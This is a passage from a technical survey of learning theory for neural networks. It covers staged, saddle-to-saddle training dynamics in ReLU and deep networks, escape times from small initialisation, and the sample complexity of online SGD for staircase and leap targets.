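That figure comes from a probability calculation. A random neuron responds to a given example with probability ½, and its output weight has the right sign with probability ½, so it matches the example with probability ¼. The chance that some example matches none of m neurons is therefore at most n(3/4)^m, which is small once m is a few times log(n). *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) proves that this many neurons is enough for gradient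 flow to reach zero loss, and that for orthogonal inputs the logarithmic number is also necessary. For 64 examples and a 95 per cent probability of success, the paper's sufficient condition is met by 29 neurons.

The proof by Dana and colleagues works at any initialisation scale, provided that each neuron's output weight is at least as large as the norm of its input weights. Its main step is to show that an example that starts with a matching neuron always keeps at least one. If the network's output on that example is too low, the matching neurons' responses grow. If the output has overshot the label, at least one matching neuron must already be responding strongly. The proof shows that the loss reaches zero, but not which interpolator the network finds.

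For orthogonal inputs, whether training reaches the interpolator of smallest norm depends largely on the network's width. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, show that training misses it with probability at least 1 − m·2^(−n\*), where m is the number of neurons and n\* is the larger of the numbers of positive and negative labels. With 64 examples, half of them positive, a network of 1,000 neurons has at most about a one in four million chance of reaching it. The result holds at every initialisation scale. The paper did not establish how much larger than the minimum the norm would be.

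Town and colleagues answer this for a range of widths in between. With high probability, half the squared norm of the weights at the end of Algorithm 1 is at most

5(√n₊ + √n₋) · max|yₖ|,

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative labels. If the labels are all of similar size, the smallest possible value also grows as √n, so the network ends within a constant factor of the optimum. If a few labels are much larger than the rest, the maximum in the bound can make it far weaker.

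The √n arises because each new neuron responds to roughly half of the remaining examples with labels of its sign, so the number of unfitted examples halves at each stage. When all the labels are 1, the neurons contribute about √(n₊/2), √(n₊/4), √(n₊/8) and so on, which adds up to about 2.4√n₊, compared with an optimum of √n₊. About log₂(n₊) neurons account for nearly all of this total. If each example had its own neuron, the sum would be n₊ instead.

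This estimate treats the active neurons as if they were chosen at random, but the procedure tends to pick neurons that match many examples or large labels. In a wider network it has more neurons to choose from, so the final norm would plausibly shrink as width grows, until it reaches the minimum at exponential width. The theorem doesn't show this, because its proof covers every possible choice of the early neurons at once and ignores the order in which the procedure picks them. The bound is therefore the same for every width it covers. Town and colleagues list the dependence on width as an open problem. Their results show that narrow networks miss the minimum norm and exponentially wide ones can reach it, but they don't show that each additional neuron makes the solution simpler.

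The norm bound also applies to a narrower range of widths than the summary "between log(n) and exponential in n" suggests. That summary fits the theorem on the jumps, which has an upper limit on width because no two neurons may have the same matching examples. With 64 examples, half of them positive, and 40 neurons, the conditions on the matching examples hold with probability above 99.9 per cent. The norm bound instead requires log(m) to be small compared with n̄^(1/8)/log(n̄), where n̄ is the smaller of n₊ and n₋. This ratio is only 2.7 even for n̄ = 10¹⁶. The norm bound therefore describes how the norm scales for enormous data sets, and the simple halving argument is a better guide to ordinary ones.

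### The claim to be the first proof

In 2022, Boursier and colleagues proved that a ReLU network leaves the origin, fits the positive labels, stays near a second saddle for a while and then fits the negative ones. The effective width grows from 0 to 1 to 2 in separate steps, which is incremental learning by any usual definition. Town and colleagues describe their later work as the first rigorous proof of incremental learning for ReLU networks, which is therefore too strong if taken literally.

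Dana and colleagues also prove that the loss can become a staircase. They arrange the initial weights so that each neuron responds only to its own group of examples, and let the number of examples go to infinity while the size of the initial weights stays fixed. The plateaus arise because the neurons' final size grows with the number of examples, so the initial weights are small only relative to the final ones.

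In both of these results, the neurons that fit the data don't affect one another, so each activates when it would have done alone. Town and colleagues were the first to handle neurons that compete for the same examples, over any number of jumps and from a random start. They acknowledge that their procedure reduces to two independent jumps under the 2022 assumptions. They also note that earlier work by Abbe and colleagues on staged learning with nonlinear activations relies on an unusual activation and training algorithm. Elsewhere in the paper, they more accurately call their result the first complete description of a saddle-to-saddle process under realistic assumptions on the architecture and the width, though their assumption on the data is still far from realistic.

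### When early alignment prevents a fit

With correlated inputs, early alignment can stop a network from ever fitting its training data. Boursier and Flammarion prove this for a family of problems with three training examples each. In one of these problems, the inputs are −0.95, 0 and 0.95, each with a second coordinate of 1 that acts as a bias, and the labels are 1, 0.1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons can fit these V-shaped data exactly.

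In this problem, every pair of input vectors has a positive inner product, and there is a single extremal vector. Every neuron with a positive output weight turns towards that vector, except those that are inactive on all the examples, which never move. The aligned neurons then grow together and behave as one neuron that is active on all three examples, so the network is linear on the data. Training converges to the best straight-line fit, which here is the constant 0.7. The loss falls from 0.335 to 0.09 and stays there.

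A neuron with a positive output weight that responded to only one of the outer examples could still lower the loss. Such neurons usually exist at the start, but early alignment turns all of them towards the common direction. Neurons with negative output weights cannot lower the loss, because any that lowered the prediction in the middle would also lower it on at least one side, which cancels or outweighs the gain.

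The failure happens at any width, including infinite width, once α is below a threshold that depends only on the data. This is surprising because Chizat and Bach (2018) and Wojtowytsch (2020) proved that infinitely wide networks reach a global minimum under certain conditions. Their proofs require the neurons to keep covering every direction throughout training. This holds for smooth activations or for ReLU networks with infinitely many examples, but a ReLU network with finitely many examples can lose this coverage during early alignment.

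Maennel and colleagues had seen the problem in the limit α → 0. They noted that there is only one extremal vector when the labels are positive and the inputs lie inside the unit ball, with a bias coordinate added, so the network ends up equivalent to a single neuron. But they expected that realistic small weights would leave some neurons in every cone that could grow later. Boursier and Flammarion's theorem shows that this expectation can be wrong at a fixed, nonzero α.

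This failure depends on the initialisation and the activation function. In the three-example problem, an unbalanced start lets some output weights change sign, and training then fits the data. Leaky ReLU neurons, which pass on a small fraction of negative inputs, also avoid the failure unless α shrinks as the width grows. Boursier and Flammarion expect similar failures on more complicated data even in these settings. In one experiment with an unbalanced start, the network became equivalent to one with five neurons, when fitting the data required eight. They suggest an intermediate α as a practical compromise between learning few directions and fitting the data. Fitting every example isn't always desirable, and they later proved for a linear data model that such an imperfect fit can generalise well.

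### Limits of orthogonal data

Orthogonal inputs prevent this failure because each example acts on its own component of every neuron, so no example can pull a neuron away from another example. The orthogonality assumption is also the main reason not to generalise from the theorem of Town and colleagues. A d-dimensional space holds at most d orthogonal vectors, so the theorem applies only when there are no more examples than input dimensions, and many data sets have far more.

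The proofs that learning happens in stages cover only inputs that are very close to orthogonal. Boursier and colleagues say that their 2022 analysis extends to inputs whose inner products are of order α, but α must be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, n. Random unit vectors in 10,000 dimensions typically have inner products of about 0.01, which is much too large. Convergence to zero loss has been proved for inputs further from orthogonal, though it doesn't show that the network learned in stages. Dana and colleagues prove it for random inputs when the dimension is at least of order n². In their simulations in 100 dimensions, training almost always reached zero loss with up to about 2,900 examples and almost never with more than 3,100, so the n² requirement probably reflects the method of proof.

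The bias towards a small norm doesn't always hold for non-orthogonal inputs either. In 2022 Boursier and colleagues believed it would, but later work found counterexamples with positively correlated inputs. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues extend one of these to training with a small penalty on the squared weights. In this example, a network of any width greater than one ends up, with high probability, equivalent to a single neuron, although a solution with two distinct neurons has a smaller norm. For orthogonal inputs and a wide enough network, the solution with the fewest neurons also has the smallest norm. Here the two differ, and early alignment favours the solution with fewer neurons.

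Orthogonality also means that the stages don't correspond to any structure in the inputs. In a linear network, the stages follow the modes of the data, so the network learns the strongest patterns first. With orthogonal inputs, no two examples are more alike than any other two. The network fits a group of examples together because one neuron happened to respond to all of them at the start, and a different random start would give different groups. The labels influence the order, since large labels speed up the neurons that match them. The theorem of Town and colleagues therefore proves that neurons can activate one at a time in a two-layer ReLU network, but not that the network learns simple patterns in the data before complex ones.

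## Deep nonlinear networks: what is proved about leaving the origin

All the ReLU theorems above concern networks with two layers of weights. For deeper nonlinear networks, the proofs stop much earlier in training, either when the weights leave the origin or when they reach the next saddle.

### A flatter saddle

A chain of single linear neurons whose weights should multiply to 2 has the loss ½(2 − product)². With two weights a and b, the loss near the origin is about 2 − 2ab, so setting both to 0.01 lowers it by about 0.0002. With three weights, setting all of them to 0.01 lowers it by only about 0.000002. In the two-weight case, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) has a negative eigenvalue at the origin, and its eigenvector, along a = b, gives the escape direction. With three weights, every second derivative at the origin is zero, so the Hessian gives no escape direction. In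 ReLU networks, the loss also has kinks at the origin, so it has no Taylor expansion in the weights there.

The way the output scales is still useful. In a linear or ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L. Near the origin the output is tiny, and the squared loss is approximately a constant minus

N(θ) = (1/n) Σₖ yₖ f(xₖ; θ),

which measures how well the output correlates with the labels. While the weights are small, training is therefore approximately gradient ascent on N.

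In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot use N to define escape directions, which replace the Hessian's eigenvectors. An escape direction is a vector ρ of squared length L that satisfies ∇N(ρ) = sρ, where s > 0 is the escape speed. Weights that start at cρ move outwards in a straight line, with dc/dt = sc^(L−1). When N is quadratic, as in a two-layer linear network, ∇N(ρ) = sρ is the eigenvector equation, and a mode of strength λ gives an escape direction of speed λ.

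From any other start, the weight vector changes direction as it grows. Its turning speed and relative growth rate both contain the factor ‖θ‖^(L−2), so rescaling time removes it from both. In rescaled time, neither the time needed to turn close to an escape direction nor the factor by which the weights grow during that time depends on α. If α is small enough, the weights are therefore still close to the origin when they get close to that direction.

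In ordinary training time, depth affects how much of the plateau the weights spend aligning. With two layers, alignment ends early in the plateau. With L ≥ 3 small layers, the alignment time and the plateau length both grow as α^(−(L−2)). Alignment still happens while the weights are small, but it can take up a substantial share of the plateau.

### Low rank in the fastest escape direction

A network can have many escape directions. Bantzis and colleagues study the one with the highest speed s\* in deep ReLU networks, and show that its weight matrices in the deeper layers are close to rank one. According to their abstract, the top singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, which gives a factor of at least 2 at layer 16 and 3 at layer 81.

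The theorem itself is weaker, because it contains a constant c that depends on the data. For layers with ℓ > c², the share of the squared singular values that lies outside the top one is at most

8c/(√ℓ − c).

If c = 1, this bound equals 1 at layer 81 and so gives no information. At layer 10,000 it is 8 per cent, so the top singular value is at least 3.4 times the next, whereas ℓ^(1/4) alone would give 10. The theorem therefore establishes how the bias towards low rank scales with depth, but not how large it is in networks of ordinary depth.

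The proof uses the fact that the product of the layers' norms is at most 1, which holds because the squared length of ρ is L. A layer can preserve the full size of its input only if that input lies mostly along one direction, so each layer whose activations spread over several directions weakens the signal. An escape direction with high escape speed therefore can't have many such layers. Bantzis and colleagues then show that, in the fastest escape direction, once the activations are nearly rank one in some layer, they stay nearly rank one in all later layers. The ReLU has little effect in these layers because few of its inputs are significantly negative.

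The early layers can have higher rank. Suppose eight points are spaced evenly around a circle, with labels alternating between 1 and −1. If every matrix in a three-layer network has rank one, the whole network acts as a single ReLU neuron, and the best escape speed is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. A first matrix of rank two allows a speed of 0.5. Its four neurons together compute |x₁| − |x₂|, and a ReLU in the next layer keeps the positive part. The result is nonzero only at two opposite points with the same label, which a single neuron can't achieve.

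In this example, c is about 38 if extra depth doesn't raise the speed above 0.5. The theorem then applies only from about layer 1,420, and its bound falls below 1 only after about layer 115,000.

The theorem also leaves open whether training finds the fastest direction. When Bantzis and colleagues maximised N on the circle data by gradient descent with the length of the weights fixed, wider networks found the faster, rank-two direction more often. But finding the fastest direction is NP-hard even for shallow networks, so in the worst case finding it may take exponentially many neurons.

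Their results for a six-layer network trained on MNIST are consistent with incremental learning. After the first plateau, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second became prominent towards the end of training. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that each later saddle raises the bottleneck rank, the smallest k for which the network's function can be computed by first reducing the input to k numbers and then computing the output from them. Bottleneck rank would play the role that rank plays in the conjecture of Jacot and colleagues for deep linear networks. Neither conjecture has been proved.

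### The number of small layers sets the waiting time

Rawal and DeWeese study how long the first escape takes in networks with smooth activations, such as tanh, when the first r layers start at scale ε and the others at ordinary size. The network has one output and trains by gradient flow on the squared loss.

Smooth activations don't exactly preserve the balance between layers that makes linear networks easy to analyse, and Rawal and DeWeese derive an exact formula for how fast it changes. Let zₗ be the inputs to the activation in layer l, and C the loss on one example. Then

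d/dt (‖Wₗ₊₁‖² − ‖Wₗ‖²) = 2E⟨Wₗ₊₁ᵀ ∂C/∂zₗ₊₁, φ(zₗ)⟩, with φ(z) = zσ′(z) − σ(z),

where E is the average over the data. The formula comes from comparing two small changes to the network. Scaling up Wₗ₊₁ multiplies the output of the activation, while scaling up Wₗ multiplies its input. For a linear activation these have the same effect, so φ is zero. For tanh, φ(z) is about −2z³/3, which is 0.7 per cent of the activation at z = 0.1 and 0.007 per cent at z = 0.01. The layers therefore stay almost balanced while the signals are small.

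A similar identity holds for the matrices Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ − WₗWₗᵀ, and so controls the directions of the weights as well as their total size. With both identities, Rawal and DeWeese show that the small layers grow together, and that the growth of the whole network follows a single number. For a linear chain whose other weights multiply to 1, the equation is

dw/dt ≈ Γw^(r−1), with Γ = ‖E[yx]‖.

Here w is the common size of the small layers, and Γ measures the linear correlation between inputs and target. The values in the table come from solving this equation for Γ = 1 and counting the network as having escaped when w reaches 0.1.

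| Layers that start small, r | Growth of the escape time | Time from ε = 0.01 | Time from ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | log(1/ε) | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1/ε | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 1/ε² | 4,950 | about 500,000 |
| 5 | 1/ε³ | about 333,000 | about 333 million |

The theorem establishes these growth rates for the nonlinear network up to constant factors, and the total number of layers affects only those constants. A twenty-layer network with two small layers therefore leaves the origin in logarithmic time, while a network with five small layers may appear not to train.

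For a fixed architecture and comparable data, the escape time is also proportional to 1/Γ. Rawal and DeWeese tested both relationships on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. After using one measured escape time to fix the unknown constant, they closely predicted the times for other targets and starting scales. They report that the predictions also held under gradient descent with finite steps and under stochastic gradient descent.

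The theory requires Γ to be positive. If the inputs are symmetric around zero and the target is x₁², then E[yx] = 0 and the theorem gives no escape time. Any escape would have to rely on weaker, higher-order correlations and would happen on a different timescale.

### Several features, one escape

Rawal and DeWeese's other main result suggests that features of clearly different strength don't always produce separate drops in the loss. Suppose the target is 3 tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussian inputs. Near the origin, the network responds only to the vector E[yx], which is proportional to (3, 1). Its output therefore grows along 3x₁ + x₂, and its overlaps with tanh(x₁) and tanh(x₂) grow together in a ratio of about 3 to 1.

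A two-layer linear network with two outputs and modes of strengths 3 and 1 would instead learn the modes one after the other. The difference arises because the input-output correlation for a single output is a vector, which has only one singular direction however many features the target contains.

The features enter through a vector sum, so they can also cancel. If two equally strong features point 120 degrees apart, and their inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, their sum is 1/√2 times as long as it would be if they were perpendicular, so the escape takes about 1.4 times as long. In 18 test conditions, predictions based on Γ had an average error of 0.8 per cent. Adding up the features' individual strengths and ignoring their directions gave an error of 49 per cent.

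This is a counterexample to the claim that the loss drops once per feature, but not to staged learning in general. Rawal and DeWeese prove only that the linear parts of the features grow together until the first escape. The network still has to learn the nonlinear remainder of each feature, and it might do so in stages.

Correlated inputs can also leave some of the linear part to be learned later. Suppose two inputs have variances 1 and 0.1, and the linear part of the target is x₁ + 3x₂. The network then grows along x₁ + 0.3x₂, because each input's coefficient is multiplied by its variance. By Rawal and DeWeese's formula, growth in this direction alone can remove at most 62 per cent of the loss that the best linear predictor would remove.

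### The path to the next saddle

Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin*, continue the analysis after the weights leave the origin. Their theorem covers networks whose output scales as a power of the weights and whose gradients have no jumps. These include deep linear networks and networks with activations such as max(0, z)², but not ordinary ReLU networks.

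They had shown in earlier work that small weights converge in direction while the network is near the origin, usually to an escape direction. The new theorem shows that, as α shrinks, the path after the escape approaches the path of a network that started exactly along that direction. Two random starts that turn towards the same escape direction therefore leave the origin along nearly the same path. The theorem requires the escape direction to be a strict local maximum of N among weights of equal length, with N curving downwards every way from it. If the limiting path ends at a saddle, the real network comes arbitrarily close to that saddle for small enough α.

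Their two-weight example has the loss (w₁² − 4)² + (w₂² − 1)². From equal small weights, w₁ grows at rate 16 and w₂ at rate 4, so the escape direction is (1, 0). The limiting path ends at the saddle (2, 0). The real path passes close to this saddle and ends at the minimum (2, 1).

| Time, for a start with both weights at 0.0007 | What happens |
|---|---|
| about 0.43 | w₁ has left the origin, while w₂ is still about 0.004 |
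| about 1.7 | w₂ has grown too, and the path has left the saddle |

The theorem covers only a fixed length of time after the first escape. The time the network spends near the second saddle, (2, 0), grows as log(1/α), so the theorem can't describe the escape from it.

The theorem does show which neurons remain inactive on the way to the next saddle. In an escape direction, the squared norm of a neuron's incoming weights is a fixed multiple of the squared norm of its outgoing weights. If one is zero, so is the other, and gradient flow then keeps both at zero. Neurons whose weights are zero in the escape direction therefore stay negligible up to the next saddle. In an experiment with 50 neurons that square their inputs, only one had weights of noticeable size just before the escape, and the same one was active at the next saddle. ReLU networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, showed a similar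 pattern with more active neurons.

### Neuron Pursuit and the later saddles

*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, a follow-up by Kumar and Haupt, studies saddles where some neurons are active and the rest have zero weights. Near such a saddle, the output splits approximately into a part that doesn't depend on the small weights and a part that scales as a power of their size. Kumar and Haupt use this to prove that a network started close enough to the saddle stays near it for a long time, while its small weights converge in direction, much as they do near the origin.

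They then turn this picture into a training algorithm, Neuron Pursuit:

1. Start with one neuron in each hidden layer and train the network from specially chosen weights.
2. Add a neuron, using a rule that fixes its layer and its incoming and outgoing weights.
3. Train the enlarged network by gradient descent, then return to step 2.

This algorithm is a counterpart, for nonlinear networks, of Li and colleagues' greedy low-rank procedure. Kumar and Haupt's experiments show that it can learn, but they are only indirect evidence about ordinary training, because adding neurons one at a time can work well even if gradient descent on a full-size network follows a different path.

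Only experiments show what happens after the network leaves one of these later saddles. Kumar and Haupt observed that gradient descent then approached another saddle of the same kind, and that the neurons that had become negligible stayed negligible on the way, but they could not prove either observation. For ReLU networks, the gap in the proof begins earlier, because no one has shown that the nearly rank-one layers stay nearly rank-one until the next saddle, even if training leaves the origin in the fastest direction. In linear networks, balance between whole weight matrices preserves their rank, but ReLU networks generally keep only each neuron's incoming and outgoing norms in balance.

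Rawal and DeWeese can't simply repeat their argument at the next saddle either. At the end of the first escape, the small layers have grown along one main direction but may still be tiny along the others. The nonlinear remainder of the target can then make them grow along those other directions, possibly after another long wait. With several outputs, even the first escape could happen in stages, and they leave that case open as well.

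## Learning from random samples: the cost of each new direction

The theorems so far concern how long gradient flow takes to learn a fixed training set. Online stochastic gradient descent (online SGD), which Saad and Solla studied in the 1990s, instead draws a new random example at every step, uses it for one update and discards it. The number of steps equals the number of examples, so a long plateau also requires many examples.

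The targets in this line of work depend on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input. In the simplest case, the input has d coordinates, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label depends on three of them, which the learner isn't told. Two such targets are the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and its last term alone, x₁x₂x₃. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) show that any method that fits a linear model on features chosen in advance needs at least on the order of d³ examples for either target. A two-layer network trained by SGD can learn the staircase from about d examples, but it can't learn the product from that few.

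### How one term exposes the next

While the network's output is still negligible, SGD changes the input weight wᵢ of a neuron with output weight a and input weights close to zero at an average rate proportional to a times the mean of yσ′(w·x)xᵢ. The mean of a product of different inputs is zero, while xᵢ² is always 1, so this rate is nonzero only if expanding yσ′(w·x)xᵢ gives a term in which each input appears an even number of times.

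At w = 0, σ′ is constant and the growth rate of wᵢ depends on the mean of yxᵢ. For the staircase, this mean is 1 for x₁ and zero for every other input, so only w₁ grows. As it grows, σ′(w·x) gains the term σ″(0)w₁x₁. Multiplied by x₂, this term correlates with x₁x₂ in the target, so w₂ starts to grow at a rate proportional to w₁. The term σ‴(0)w₁w₂x₁x₂, multiplied by x₃, then correlates with x₁x₂x₃ in the target, and w₃ starts to grow.

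When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the leading term in the rate of change of w₁ is σ‴(0)w₂w₃, and the terms for w₂ and w₃ have the same form. If the neuron's weight vector starts with length 1 in a random direction, each of its d weights has size about 1/√d, so the initial rate is about 1/d. With 1,000 inputs, that is about a thousand times smaller than the rate for w₁ in the staircase.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, estimate heuristically how many examples this takes. Let the target be a product of k inputs, with k at least 3, and let α be the common size of the relevant weights, starting at 1/√d. With learning rate η, each step increases α by about ηα^(k−1) on average. For α to reach a fixed size after T steps, ηT has to be about d^(k/2−1). Each step uses a single example, so it also adds a random error of size about η. Over T steps these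 errors accumulate to about η√T, which has to stay below the starting value 1/√d. Both conditions can hold only if T is at least about d^(k−1).

The growth equation is the same power law as in the tensor model of Yarotsky and colleagues and in Rawal and DeWeese's networks with several small layers. Here the quantity that starts small is the overlap between a neuron and the relevant inputs, even though the neuron has length 1.

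### Merged staircases and leaps

A function has the merged-staircase property if one can order its terms so that each contains at most one input missing from the earlier terms. The staircase above has this property, and so does x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄. The functions x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ don't.

In 2022, Abbe and colleagues proved that two-layer networks whose output is an average over the neurons can learn from a number of examples proportional to d only if this property holds. As d grows, the starting weights on the relevant inputs shrink to zero, and training approaches a limit where they start at exactly zero. Without the property, some of these weights stay at zero in that limit, and the error never falls below a positive constant.

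The converse has exceptions. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ has the property, but swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves it unchanged. In the limit, training therefore keeps w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = w₄ in every neuron, so the network must give x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ the same coefficient and can't fit the target. Abbe and colleagues prove that such cases are rare, in that almost every choice of coefficients gives a learnable function. Their proof trains the input weights first and the output weights afterwards, with the activation (1 + z)^L, where L = 2^(8P) for P relevant inputs. For three relevant inputs, the degree L is 16,777,216. They also extend the result to other activations, with a technical caveat for those that aren't polynomials. For plain staircases such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a smooth enough activation with nonzero derivatives at zero is sufficient.

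The 2023 paper introduces the leap to cover functions without the property. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one term adds when the terms are listed in the order that makes this number smallest. The staircase adds one input at a time, so its leap is 1, while the product adds three at once and has leap 3. For Gaussian inputs, the terms are products of Hermite polynomials (He₀, He₁, He₂ and so on, one for each degree), which are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution. Each new input then counts as many times as the degree of its polynomial, so He₃(x₁) has leap 3.

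Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD needs about d^max(leap−1, 1) examples, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of relevant directions is fixed. Each step computes a gradient with d components per neuron, so the total computation is about d^max(leap, 2). The table shows these estimates for d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Target | Leap | Examples, linear methods (at least) | Examples, online SGD | Computation, online SGD |
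|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 10⁹ | 10³ | 10⁶ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10¹⁸ | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |

The last two rows show that adding a term to a function can mean that far fewer samples are needed to learn it. The number of samples SGD needs depends on the largest gap between one term and the next, whereas for a linear method it depends on the degree of the target.

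### What has been proved about larger leaps

The 2023 theorem covers two-layer networks with a smooth activation, Gaussian inputs, and targets made of nested terms, each of which contains the previous one and raises the degree by at least two. Training again takes the layers in turn, and projects the input weights after each step to keep them from growing too large. The output weights start tiny, so the neurons hardly influence one another. Suitable neurons then align with all the relevant inputs in about d^(leap−1) steps. The proof that the output weights can then fit the target covers only sums of nested products and single Hermite polynomials.

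While the input weights align, the output stays negligible and the loss hardly moves. The theorem therefore proves only that the network finds the relevant inputs one group after another, not that the loss falls in stages. With a fixed step size, it also gives only the total time correctly. Proving the shorter times for the smaller leaps requires varying the step size and assuming that the leaps increase.

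The evidence for stages in the loss comes from simulations of ordinary SGD. In one, the target had nested terms with 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs out of 100, and the network had 300 neurons, with both layers trained at once. The loss fell once for each term, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, as the conjecture predicts. In deeper networks trained on x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆, the plateaus became clearer as d rose from 50 to 400.

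Training on the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ produces no such plateaus. A network with 50 inputs and 1,000 neurons learned all three relevant inputs in fewer than 5,000 steps, without stopping near a saddle. Learning one input makes the next one easy so quickly that the stages overlap, so a long plateau requires a target with a larger leap.

A matching lower bound holds for a different kind of algorithm, one that learns about the data only through noisy averages of the label times some function of the input. For ±1 inputs, such an algorithm has complexity of at least order d^leap. Online SGD works from single examples, so it isn't this kind of algorithm, and the bound supports the conjecture without proving it. The leap doesn't limit every learning algorithm. Abbe and colleagues cite a specialised one that learns polynomials of a few Gaussian directions from about d examples, whatever their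 leap.

Reusing examples may also reduce how many are needed. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that about d^max(leap/2, 1) distinct examples are enough with repeated passes over the data. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) used repeated data to train transformers and ordinary fully connected networks on parities, which are products of inputs such as x₁x₂x₃. The parities in these experiments included about half the inputs, and longer ones were harder to learn. With a fixed number of updates, transformers sometimes did worse on a larger training set because the extra examples slowed optimisation. When training reuses data, the number of distinct examples needed therefore has to be counted separately from the number of steps.

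### Learning the shape of a function along one direction

The leap measures how hard it is to find new directions. Once a network has found a direction u, it still has to learn how the label varies along it. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2023) study this for targets φ(u·x) with Gaussian inputs in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*.

In their network, the input weights of every neuron keep length 1, and the output weights start at ordinary size but learn 1/ε times faster. Let sᵢ be the overlap of neuron i with u and aᵢ its output weight. For a very wide network in high dimension, the loss is

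½ Σₖ (φₖ − σₖ · mean of aᵢsᵢᵏ)²,

where φₖ and σₖ are the Hermite coefficients of the target and the activation. Since the overlaps start near zero, sᵢᵏ is far smaller for high k than for low k, and the low degrees come first. After the linear stage, the overlaps are of order ε^(1/4) and the output weights of order ε^(−1/4). For ε = 10⁻⁶ these are about 0.03 and 30. The product as is then about 1, enough to fit the linear part, while as² is still only 0.03.

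Berthier and colleagues propose that this continues degree by degree. The table shows their time scales without constants.

| Part of the target | When the network learns it | For ε = 10⁻⁶ | How long the drop takes | For ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) | 0.014 | ε^(1/2) | 0.001 |
| Quadratic | ε^(1/4) | 0.03 | ε^(1/3) | 0.01 |
| Cubic | ε^(1/6) | 0.1 | ε^(1/4) | 0.03 |

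The later stages become distinct only very slowly as ε shrinks. The quadratic and cubic drops take about ε^(1/12) times as long as the wait before them. This ratio is still a third at ε = 10⁻⁶ and reaches a tenth only at ε = 10⁻¹². In a simulation with ten neurons and ε = 10⁻⁶, the constant, linear and quadratic parts appeared in separate phases, but testing higher degrees would have taken too much computation.

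The reduction to overlaps and output weights is a theorem. For the later stages, Berthier and colleagues prove the timing only in a simplified model, where the activation contains a single Hermite polynomial and the neurons enter the stage in a suitable state. If neurons enter in an unsuitable state, their overlaps shrink to zero and they contribute nothing to later learning. The order also fails if the target has no constant or linear part. If the activation has no Hermite polynomial of some degree, the network never learns the part of the target of that degree.

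Where the order does hold, online SGD reaches any chosen error ε with a number of examples proportional to d. This is the scaling expected from a leap of 1, the leap of any function of one direction with a linear part. But the constant in the proof grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε, so the theorem is of little use for estimating how many examples are needed in practice.

### Small weights and small overlaps

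None of the neurons in this model start with input weights of small norm, but the small ratio of learning rates has some of the same effect. If we replace the output weight a with b = √ε·a, then b learns at the same speed as the input weights and starts at order √ε, while the network multiplies its output by 1/√ε. The fast output layer is therefore equivalent to a layer that starts small and has its output amplified.

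*Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* needs no such ratio. Its target is a sum of r terms σ(vⱼ·x), where the directions vⱼ are at right angles and σ is an even function such as the absolute value. The network is an average of terms ‖wᵢ‖²σ(wᵢ·x/‖wᵢ‖), and every neuron starts with length about 1. The training set is fixed, but random and large enough for the results to hold on new data. The paper proves that the loss falls in three stages:

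1. At time about 1/r, the network fits the mean of the target. This fixes the average squared length of the neurons, which the paper calls their mass, at about r.
2. At time about 1, it fits the second-degree part. Mass moves from irrelevant directions into the space spanned by the vⱼ.
3. At time about r, it fits the rest. Mass moves from neurons that point between the vⱼ to neurons aligned with a single one.

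The second stage can't find the individual directions, because the second-degree part of the target is the same for any set of r perpendicular directions in that space. For the absolute value and r = 20, the loss starts above 100, and the two plateaus are at about 3.6 and 0.45.

With small initial weights, dormant neurons grow almost independently until one becomes active. Here, the network's output matters from the start, and after the first stage one group of neurons can gain mass only if another loses it. The equations resemble the Lotka–Volterra equations that Berthier used for diagonal networks, except that the species compete rather than help one another.

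The theorem requires weight decay, a short interval with modified learning rates, at least d³ neurons and slightly more than d³ examples. It also requires r/(log r)² > (log d)² and r(log r)² < (log d)³, which no value of d satisfies when r = 20. A simulation with ordinary gradient descent still showed the same stages for r = 20, d = 100, 250 neurons and 50,000 examples, so the real requirements are probably much milder.

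These results show that incremental learning does not require small initial weights. A random neuron of any length has an overlap of only about 1/√d with a given hidden direction, which in high dimension can be small enough to delay learning for a long time. How the output scales with width still matters. Berthier and colleagues point out that the standard initialisation in software puts very wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime, where they behave like kernel methods, a type of linear method. They also cite work showing that kernel methods can have plateaus in high dimension too, as they learn polynomials of increasing degree. However, a kernel method needs about dᵏ examples to learn degree k. Its loss is also convex in its coefficients, so these plateaus do not occur near saddles.

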